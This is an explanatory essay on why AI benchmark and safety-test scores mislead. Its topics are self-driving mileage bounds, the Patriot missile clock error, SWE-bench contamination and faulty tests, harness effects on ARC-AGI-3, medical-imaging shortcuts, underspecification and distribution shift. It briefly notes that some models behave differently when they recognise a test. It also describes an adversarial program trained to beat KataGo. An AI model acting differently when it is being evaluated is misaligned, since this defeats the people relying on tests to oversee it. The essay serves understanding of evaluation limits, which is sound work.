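These figures depend on several assumptions, most of which make the task look easier than it is. The formulas use one constant failure rate, so the cars' software must not change in ways that affect safety during testing. Kalra and Paddock also treat the human death rate as fixed and known, though they note that it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Allowing for that uncertainty would require still more miles. On the other hand, fewer miles might be enough if regulators only wanted evidence that driverless cars are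 not much worse than human drivers, and the cars were in fact better.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish whether self-driving cars are safe by test-driving them before release, and that simulations and pilot schemes will leave some uncertainty too. Waymo has since driven far more miles than any fleet had in 2016, but it drove most of them after opening its taxi service to the public, too late to inform the original decision to release the cars.

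Peter Bishop calculated from the RAND graph that driving a hundred cars 10,000 miles each without a crash would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that they match the human crash rate. Replying on a mailing list for safety engineers, Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added the most important qualification, which is that this holds only if the cars meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, and meet them as often.

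### Tests that leave out the conditions that matter

Like any test score, the 3/n bound applies to real use only if the testers drew their cases at random from real use.

Suppose a driverless car completes 1,000 test trips without a failure, ten of them in heavy rain. The bound on its failure rate is 0.3% for all trips, but solving the same equation with n = 10 gives a bound of 26% for trips in heavy rain. If the company then expands to a city where a fifth of trips are in heavy rain, failures in those conditions could affect about 5% of all trips there and still be consistent with the test results. If none of the test trips was in snow, the results put no limit on how often the car fails in snow. Two models with the same score can also behave differently on cases the test leaves out, because training can produce many models that do equally well on the same examples.

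In the 1991 Gulf War, 28 American soldiers died after a weapon was used in conditions its designers had not planned for. On 25 February an Iraqi Scud missile hit their barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. A Patriot battery, a set of missile launchers with its own radar and computer, was protecting the air base there but never fired at the Scud. The official account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, which checked the Army's explanation against the instructions in the battery's computer program.

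When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where it would appear next and searched only the range gate, a limited area of sky around that point. If the object appeared there, the system tracked it. The prediction depended on the time, which the computer's clock counted in whole tenths of a second. The software converted this count into seconds using registers only 24 bits long.

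A tenth cannot be written exactly in binary, just as a third cannot be written exactly as a decimal. Cutting it off after 23 binary places gives 838,860/8,388,608, which is about 0.000000095 too small. The clock therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds at every tick. Dividing GAO's total error by the number of ticks gives the same figure. The clock ticked 3.6 million times in 100 hours, so the error grew to 0.3433 seconds. GAO calculated how far this would move the range gate.

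| Hours of continuous running | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the system would lose a Scud because it would fall outside the range gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. GAO's figure of 687 metres is how far the radar's search area was from the right place, not how far an interceptor missed by, because none was launched. That figure implies a Scud travelling at about 2,000 metres a second. At the speed GAO gives elsewhere, 3,750 miles an hour, the shift would be about 575 metres. At either speed, the shift was about five times what the system could tolerate.

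The Patriot's designers built it for Europe, to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour, and they expected crews to run it for only a few hours before moving on. The shift grows with both the target's speed and the running time. It is about nine metres after four hours against a target flying at 1,500 miles an hour. The system would have passed a test under those conditions every time, even if testers had repeated it a million times.

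On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system would lose a Scud at a 50% shift, which it would reach after about 20 hours if the shift grew in proportion to running time. Army officials did not calculate this from the data, and they assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for so long. They corrected the software, and on 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, but did not say how long was too long. Crews could have reset the clock by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

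According to GAO, the corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army documents quoted in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) indicate that it reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, but nobody installed it in this battery until after the attack. Both accounts can be right if the software then took two days to reach Dhahran. The Israelis had found the problem using portable data recorders, which US commanders had turned down for fear of causing an unexpected shutdown.

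### What a good average can hide

Even when the conditions are right, a single score can count trivial and deadly mistakes together. In the RAND table, a fleet must drive 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that it matches human drivers on crashes, and 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches them on deaths. A company could therefore have good evidence that its cars seldom crash but almost none about whether they kill more people than human drivers do. Google's driverless cars were in roughly this position by the end of 2015, after about 1.3 million miles and eleven crashes, none of them fatal. Kalra and Paddock cite a study that found the cars might have fewer crashes involving only property damage than human drivers, but had too few miles of data to compare injuries or deaths.

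Test scores for AI models usually count every mistake equally. Suppose two medical chatbots are each tested on 10,000 questions. The first makes 100 mistakes, all about clinic opening hours. The second makes only 50, but five of them recommend a fatal dose. The second chatbot scores higher, 99.5% to 99.0%, even though it is dangerous and the first is harmless.

Testers should count severe errors separately, but these errors are rare, so the 3/n bound again limits what the tests can show. A chatbot that recommends no fatal doses in 10,000 test questions might still recommend three in every 10,000 answers.

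### Reused and leaked questions

A test set also becomes less reliable as developers reuse it to choose between models. Suppose they train 100 versions of a model, each right on 90% of cases, and test them all on the same 1,000 questions. Chance alone moves each score by about one percentage point. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 100 will typically score about 92.4%, although it is no more accurate than the others. A developer who picks that version and publishes its score has, without cheating, overstated its accuracy.

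Leaked test questions cause a bigger distortion. Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and that text can include public tests and their answers. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that are easy for people but have been hard for AI systems, try to prevent this by withholding questions. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), they report top scores only on question sets that are not fully public.

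SWE-bench Verified had no such protection. It is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real repairs to public software. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the repair, and writes its own fix, which hidden tests check. Developers widely used the set to measure progress after its release in August 2024, but in February 2026 OpenAI, which had created the Verified set, stopped reporting scores on it.

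OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models over up to 15 turns to see what they remembered. All three, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the description and the official fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word. GPT-5 knew the solutions and could have given them away, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints.

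Recall of this kind doesn't show how many points each model gained. But OpenAI found that models which had seen a problem were more likely to solve it. It also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company's researchers considered almost impossible as written. In one of these, the hidden tests required a setting that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that the setting had appeared in a particular release of the software.

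### When the answer key is wrong

Those problems were almost impossible because the hidden tests were faulty. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, often failed to solve. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a programmer who fixed the bug perfectly but chose another name would fail.

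Because OpenAI picked the 138 problems for their difficulty, the 59.4% can't be applied to all 500. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. If no model could solve any of those without inside knowledge, a model that lacked it could not score much above 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so little room for improvement remained, and a model could raise its score by remembering answers as well as by programming better. OpenAI has an interest in how people read these scores because it competes on them, but it included its own model among those with leaked answers, and Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test itself, labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

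OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and later in 2026 audited that too. The best models' scores on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's report on the audit, estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken. AI agents with a human supervisor judged 200 problems to be broken, while experienced engineers judged 249 to be broken. After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

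If 30% of the problems are broken, a model that passes 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. This is possible because some faulty tests check too little and accept a half-finished repair. The engineers named this as the main flaw in 9.4% of all the problems, and the agents in 4.1%. These tests are more worrying for safety than tests that reject good work, as in the get_annotation case, because an unfairly rejected fix only makes a model look worse than it is, while a half-finished repair that passes may go into a working product. The engineers reviewed only the problems that an automatic filter had flagged, so they may have missed others.

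### One model, two scores

The same model can get very different scores on a test depending on the set-up, even if the questions are good and the answers are correct. In ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in the ARC series, a model has to work out the rules and the goal of small game-like worlds without instructions. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

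The difference came from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test and determines what the model can carry over from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between steps and condenses long histories so that earlier work stays available. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* stresses that the model was the same in both.

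Memory mattered more than reasoning effort here. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with about $26,000. OpenAI had already found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

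Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits that it printed this comparison without mentioning the harness. The improvement from 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% is still very large, but much of the reported gap came from the harness.

Neither figure is the model's true ability. A business whose software discards the model's reasoning after each step may get much worse results than the higher score suggests. Conversely, a laboratory that tests for a dangerous skill in a set-up that handicaps the model may conclude that the skill is absent, and someone with better software may later find it. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use, even if the set-up is otherwise the same.

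## Why do trained models work only in narrow conditions?

Whether a model works in conditions that its tests left out depends on what it learned in training. Training rewards any pattern that leads to right answers on the training examples, even one unrelated to why those answers are right. Such a pattern can hold in one hospital and fail in the next, and the test score doesn't show which pattern a model relies on.

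### Judging a bird by its background

A *shortcut* is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives an example from image recognition. Photographs usually show cars in cities and birds in nature, so a model can often identify the object from the background alone.

Suppose a developer trains a model to sort photographs into birds and cars, with equal numbers of each. The object's shape gives the right label only 90% of the time, because some objects are blurred or half hidden. The background gives the right label 95% of the time. Training favours the background, because a model that uses it makes half as many errors as one that uses shape.

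A model could use both cues, but in this case it would be no more accurate. If each cue points to one label and the two go wrong independently, they disagree on 14% of photographs. Only the background is right in 9.5% of photographs (0.95 × 0.10), and only the shape is right in 4.5% (0.90 × 0.05), so the best policy is to trust the background whenever they disagree. When they agree, both give the same label, so the best combination of the two cues always gives the same label as the background alone.

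If people then use the model where birds and cars appear equally often against every background, its accuracy falls to 50%, no better than chance. A model that used shape would stay at 90%, but the developer would have rejected it because it scored five points lower on the test. Users also get no warning from the background model's confidence scores. If it learned from the training data to be 95% confident in its answers, it stays 95% confident when half of them are wrong.

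Ten times as many photographs of the same kind would not change this. Different photographs would. If a share s of the training photographs had uninformative backgrounds, the background would give the right label with probability

0.95(1 − s) + 0.5s,

which falls below 90% once s is more than one in nine. The developer would have to know that the background was the problem, though, and no general rule identifies the right cue. Teney and colleagues point out that for traffic signs, it would be sensible to rely on colour rather than shape.

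### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found the same problem in medical images. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and a network in Indiana. They trained pneumonia-detection models on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then tested each model on new images from the hospitals that had supplied its training data and from other hospitals.

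They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

The model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems together, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower on the Mount Sinai images alone (0.805) and on the NIH images alone (0.733). It did better on the mixture because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% of NIH's, so where an X-ray came from was a strong clue to whether it was positive. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without considering the patient's lungs, would get an AUC of 0.861 on the mixture.

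Zech and colleagues trained a separate model to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right on more than 99.9% of images from each of the two hospital systems. Technicians place a small metal marker in the image to distinguish left from right, and these markers differed between hospitals. But the model could identify the hospital without them, from most regions of an image alone.

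The researchers then tested directly whether models relied on this. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. The sets differed only in how many of the pneumonia cases came from each system.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC on images from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
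| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its own test. As the rates became more unequal, its score on its own test rose, but it tended to do worse in Indiana. A developer who saw only the middle column would choose the model that did worst in Indiana.

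This experiment is better evidence than the plain comparison between hospitals, which differ in many ways. At Mount Sinai, for instance, an X-ray was labeled positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The Indiana result is weaker evidence because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, so the true value behind the 0.641 could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.55 to 0.73. Models trained on a single hospital system also did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at home, although they did worse at each other's hospitals.

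Training and using a model in one hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a model could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray was taken on the wards or in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored one department's images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

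### Covid-19 and the letter in the corner

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many research groups announced models that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. Many of these groups had taken all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the collections, however trivial, predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a model that detects COVID-19 on X-rays. The positive images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and the negative images from the NIH. The model's AUC was 0.992 on new images from these sources but 0.76 on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Random guessing gives 0.5, so the model lost about half of its advantage over chance.

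A model trained on the Spanish images was expected to work better on other datasets, because its positive and negative cases came from one region. Its score fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when it was tested on the first dataset.

To find out what the model was using, the researchers edited individual X-rays. They took an image from a patient without Covid-19 and replaced its left-right marker with one from a positive image. The model's estimated chance of Covid-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had a much smaller effect. In another image, moving the shoulders up to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, multiplied the predicted odds by more than 600, although the estimate stayed below 1%. These are single cases and do not show how much the marker mattered on average. When the researchers swapped markers that their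 analysis had not flagged as important, the predictions did not change significantly.

DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations for the drop in performance on images from new hospitals. Simpler models did no better on these images, so excessive complexity was not the cause. The drop also remained when they counted as positive only patients whose X-rays a radiologist judged to show signs of the disease, which ruled out the definition of a positive case.

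They also warn that testing at a second hospital can miss a shortcut, because some shortcuts work at both. Their models used the position of the patient's body, which differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. Zech and colleagues describe a similar danger with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a tube in the chest. A model could learn to detect the tube and do well in tests on any hospital's records, but miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

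These models harmed few patients, if any. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the researchers worked, reported that DeGrave thought it safe to assume that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent". At least one of the models he criticised had reached several hospitals, but possibly only for research.

Later work supports the diagnosis and suggests a possible remedy. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that each test for one irrelevant property of an image. If a detector can separate positive from negative cases using that property alone, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular dataset that computer scientists assembled, but none in three datasets that medical professionals curated, though those three may contain other shortcuts.

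Carefully collecting data doesn't guarantee stable performance either. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) trained a Covid-19 model on patients from one institution. The model had an AUC of 0.76 on its own test set and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that covered a longer period. The drop may have come from changes in the disease or the patients rather than from a shortcut.

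### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the example of birds and cars, the model relied on the background because it was a better guide than shape in training. If shape and background had each been right 95% of the time, relying on either one would have produced the same score. What the model learned would then have depended on chance factors such as the random starting values of its parameters.

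Training can produce many models that have equal test scores but behave differently in use, which is called *underspecification*. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), by a large team mostly from Google, is the main study of the problem.

They begin with a model of an epidemic that has only two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the number of days for which they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate

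β − 1/D.

Early in an epidemic, case data determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average duration of infection in days. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1. Under the standard equations, about 30% of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case, and about 1.5% in the second. Both versions match every observation so far, and more data from the same early weeks would not help to choose between them. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure started.

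Epidemiologists deal with this by using outside knowledge, such as measurements of how long patients stay infectious. But a modern neural network has millions of unknowns, and nobody knows what most of them mean.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard model, ResNet-50, to name the objects in photographs from ImageNet, a widely used collection. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting parameters. They did much the same with 30 copies of a larger model called BiT, which had first trained on a far bigger collection of images. Then they gave both groups *stress tests*, which check behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover. Some used the ordinary test photographs with artificial damage. Another used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table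 gives each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test photographs | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

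The copies scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but the ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would typically be about 11 points apart on pixelated photographs and half a point apart on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs predicted little or nothing about its score on damaged ones. Copies with similar total scores often disagreed about individual pictures. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 16% of ordinary photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs.

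The results for language were similar. The team trained the language model BERT five times from scratch and then adapted each version to each task 20 times, which gave 100 models per task. All 100 models were about equally good at rating how similar two sentences are in meaning, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. In the stress test, the team looked for a shortcut based on gender. They checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for many professions. A model that ignores gender should show no preference. The models' preferences had a correlation of 0.3 to 0.7 with the real share of women in each profession, depending on the random seed used in training.

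A model's reliance on gender was only weakly linked to its score on the main task, so a model doesn't need this shortcut to do well. Developers could have had a model that used it much less, with little or no loss of accuracy, but they couldn't have identified it from the ordinary test.

The medical results in the same study are less dramatic. Ten models that detected eye disease in photographs of the retina differed more from one another on images from a type of camera not used in their training than on the standard test. Ten models for skin conditions seemed to differ by more than chance would explain on one of the skin types, but D'Amour and colleagues treat that result as exploratory.

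Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that DeGrave's team audited hundreds of models because chance in training can lead to a range of different models.

### How this differs from distribution shift

Every form of distribution shift is a change in the data. Such a change exposes underspecification, which is a property of the training process and exists before the shift.

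Shift and underspecification also produce different patterns of failure. If a shift alone caused the failure, all the models from the same training process should fail in the same way. In the example of the birds and cars, every well-trained model would learn to use the background. D'Amour and colleagues mention a real case, a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Any model with the highest possible score on those photographs would have had to use the ink, because the marks reflected the doctors' judgement. With underspecification, some models from the same process fail and others work, so a model that works may have been available all along.

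The two problems often occur together, and the Covid-19 studies probably contain both, but the remedy depends on which one dominates. If the wrong pattern fits the training data best, developers need different data. If several patterns fit equally well, developers could train several models and keep the one that does best on a suitable stress test. That works only for conditions they have thought of. In the language experiments, success on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of success on another.

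Underspecification also limits what a safety test can establish about a product that its maker keeps updating. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies only to the particular trained model tested, not to its design or training method. A company that retrains a model on the same data with a new random seed may get the same test score but different failures. Pump manufacturers face this problem far less, because two pumps from one production line respond to cold or overload in much the same way.

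### Strong programs that lose to weak play

*Brittleness* is a sharp loss of performance when conditions change slightly. Programs that play the board game Go are brittle even though they play better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them completely. The strongest programs learned mainly by playing huge numbers of games against themselves.

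In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It played a fixed copy of KataGo repeatedly and learned whatever led to wins. It came to win more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a strength no human can match, yet human amateurs can easily beat the attacking program. It wins by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones around a group of the attacker's stones, then surrounding the ring. KataGo does not react to the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The method also worked against other top Go programs, and a skilled human can learn to use it without a computer's help.

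The board and the rules were the same as in KataGo's training, and only the kind of position was new. KataGo rarely had to learn how to deal with such rings, probably because neither side tries to form them when it plays itself. Its record against professionals could not have revealed this weakness, because they don't try to form such rings either.

The 97% figure measures how well the trick works for an opponent who knows it, not how reliable KataGo is in ordinary games. Someone had to train a program to find the trick, so the result is most relevant to systems that people have a reason to attack, such as spam filters or fraud detectors. It is weaker evidence about systems with only ordinary users.

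Attempts to fix this flaw have had limited success. KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training, which helped against the original attack. In 2024 several of the same researchers tested that defence and two others. The second defence trained an attacker and a defender against each other over many rounds, and the third used a different type of neural network. All three gave some protection against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat each of them, mostly with variations on the same encirclement. Go ought to be one of the easier settings for fixing such a flaw, since the rules never change, practice games are easy to generate and the winner is always clear.

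### Do larger models and more data solve the problem?

Some researchers expect brittleness to fade as models grow and train on more data, while others think it only shifts to conditions that nobody has tested yet.

D'Amour and colleagues' image results contain evidence for both views. BiT, which is larger and was trained on much more data, did far better than ResNet-50 on every stress test. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points and BiT's by about 31. On ObjectNet, BiT was right twice as often. BiT is the better choice of the two for use outdoors or with a cheap camera.

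The differences between copies shrank on pixelated images but more than doubled on ObjectNet and on images with altered contrast. The study may understate these differences for BiT, because all 30 copies shared the same initial training and differed only in the last stage. In the language experiments, the random seed for the initial training also mattered. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that as models grow, underspecification may account for a larger share of the remaining possible improvement.

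Teney and colleagues argue that robust models "cannot emerge from simply scaling up data and architectures". If two patterns predict the label equally well in the training data, neither that data nor a larger sample of the same kind contains the information needed to choose between them. Someone has to supply that information, for example by specifying that labels refer to objects, not scenery. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* likewise warns that adding data does not necessarily prevent shortcuts in medical images.

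The argument is sound, but it applies only to adding more data of the same kind. Developers usually enlarge a dataset by adding new sources, and photographs from a thousand places will include some birds on pavements. In the earlier example, one photograph in nine was enough to make shape the better guide.

The pneumonia study suggests that training on data from more sources can help, provided the model can't use the source to predict the disease. The model trained on two hospital systems had an inflated score on its own test, but it also had the highest AUC in Indiana, 0.815, compared with 0.756 and 0.725 for the models trained on one system. Indiana had so few cases that the difference could be due to chance. In the experiment with engineered disease rates, the amount of data stayed the same, and results in Indiana got worse as the disease became more closely tied to one hospital.

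GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, even when both ran in the same set-up. A model that could only repeat familiar patterns would be unlikely to improve that much. But the scores don't show how much of the gain came from size and data and how much from other changes in training.

Training on more images may also cause errors. In 2025, An Vo and colleagues showed leading image-reading models pictures of well-known things with a detail changed, such as a sports logo with four stripes instead of three, and asked them to count. On average, the models were right about 17% of the time. They had learned from far more images than BiT, which may have contributed to the errors, because they had seen the three-stripe version so often that they gave the familiar number without counting.

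Kaixuan Huang and colleagues (2025) tested language models on difficult mathematics problems, rewritten to look almost the same but need a different method. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini fell by about 16 percentage points, and that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking by about 13. Developers have since replaced both models. The newer models may do better on these problems, but that alone wouldn't show that the weakness has gone, because developers can train on published examples, as KataGo's developers did with positions it used to lose.

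On balance, scale seems to make models much less brittle, especially under common difficulties such as blur or poor light. There is much less evidence that it removes rare and peculiar failures, which are also the ones a long run of random tests is most likely to miss.

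## What changes between the tests and the years of use?

A model can do well in tests and still go wrong later, because the world changes while the model stays the same. Hospitals buy new scanners, diseases become rarer, and the model's own warnings change how doctors treat patients. Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, because hospitals record what happens to each patient, so researchers can check old predictions against the outcomes.

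### Three kinds of distribution shift

For a model that reads X-rays, the input x is the image and the right answer y is whether the patient has the disease. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (Piratla, 2023) classifies distribution shifts by what changes: how common each input is, P(x); how common each answer is, P(y); or how likely each answer is for a given input, P(y | x).

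In a *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but the right answer to any given input stays the same. Piratla cites research in which leading speech-recognition systems got about 4% of words wrong for speakers of American English and 11% to 55% wrong for speakers with Indian accents. A model can fail under such a shift because it learned from too few inputs of the new kind. It can also fail because only part of the input may have a stable relation to the answer, while the model also relies on shortcuts that worked only in the training data.

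In a *label shift*, some answers become more or less common, but each kind of case looks the same as before. For example, a vaccine might halve the number of people with pneumonia without changing how pneumonia looks on an X-ray.

*Concept shift* is a change in the correct answer for a given input. In 2016 an international group of specialists changed the definition of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. A patient with the same symptoms and test results might have sepsis under the old definition but not under the new one.

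*Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* describes a concept shift that severely affected models predicting which callers would hang up before anyone answered. The call centre reorganised its staff, and fewer callers gave up. On calls from the final period, models trained on the oldest data had an AUC of 0.32 to 0.38. That is worse than guessing, because they tended to rank callers who waited as more likely to hang up than callers who did hang up. When the researchers added operational data, the best model trained on the old calls reached 0.715.

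That improvement shows that the type of shift depends partly on which inputs the model has. Hiring more people to answer the phones changes the relation between a model's inputs and the answer, unless the number of staff is one of those inputs, in which case only that input changes. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) notes that the different shifts often occur together in practice.

### When a disease becomes rarer

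Label shift can ruin a detector's usefulness without making it any worse at telling sick people from healthy ones. Two numbers describe a detector of this kind. Its *sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of people without the disease that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose both are 90%. If a share p of the people tested have the disease, the share of alarms that are true is

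0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)).

The table applies this to 1,000 people in a specialist clinic, where 20% have the disease, and 1,000 in a general screening programme, where 2% have it.

| | Clinic (20% have the disease) | Screening (2% have the disease) |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| True alarms | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 69% | 16% |
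| Share of all answers that are right | 90% | 90% |

In the screening programme, five out of six alarms are false, and doctors who see that many may start to ignore the alarms. The detector's accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because it is 90% in both places. For 69% of the alarms to be true there too, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.2%. Developers often collect test cases where the disease is common, because they need enough sick patients to measure sensitivity, so test results tend to make the alarms look more trustworthy than they will be in wider use.

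A hospital can correct for a change in prevalence if it knows the new prevalence and is sure that nothing else has changed. The odds of having the disease are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, in the clinic and 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204, in the screening programme, which is 12.25 times lower. An alarm in the clinic has odds of 180 to 80, or 2.25, of being true. Dividing by 12.25 gives odds of about 0.18 in the screening programme, which is equivalent to the 16% probability in the table.

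The effect also makes it harder to tell whether a model is getting worse. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* followed a model for a year, while the share of claims insurers refused fell from 44.8% to 33.0%. One common score, which depends on how many alarms are true, dropped from 0.881 in the first month to 0.777 over the whole year. The AUC, which does not depend on how common refusals are, fell by only 0.035. The first score alone would therefore have greatly exaggerated the model's decline.

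For the same reason, a large fall in the AUC must have a cause other than a change in prevalence. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* describes a model that predicted which hospital infections would resist every drug. It had an AUC of 0.924 on data from 2020 to 2023 and 0.586 on data from 2024. Over the same time, the share of infections with total resistance fell from 75.7% to 37.6%, which can't by itself explain the lower AUC. Either the infections also changed in other ways or the original score was too high. The 2024 data covered only 60 cases, so the true AUC for that year could plausibly be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.70.

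### A mathematical limit on error in new conditions

An engineer would ideally like a guarantee that a model with a 5% error rate in its tests will have an error rate of no more than, say, 8% in a new hospital. The best-known result of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving out an allowance for limited data, it is

e_new ≤ e_old + d/2 + λ.

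Here e_old is the model's error rate in the old conditions, and e_new is its error rate in the new ones. The other two terms depend on the whole family of models from which training selected this one, such as a neural network with every possible setting of its parameters.

The term d measures how different the inputs are between the old conditions and the new ones. Two models from the family may disagree with each other more often in one set of conditions than in the other, and d/2 is the largest such difference in disagreement rate for any pair. Measuring disagreement requires only inputs, not right answers. The last term, λ, is the lowest total that any single model in the family can achieve when its error rates in the old and new conditions are added together. If no model works well in both, λ is large. A strong concept shift has this effect, because a model that gives the right answer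 under the old relation gives the wrong one under the new.

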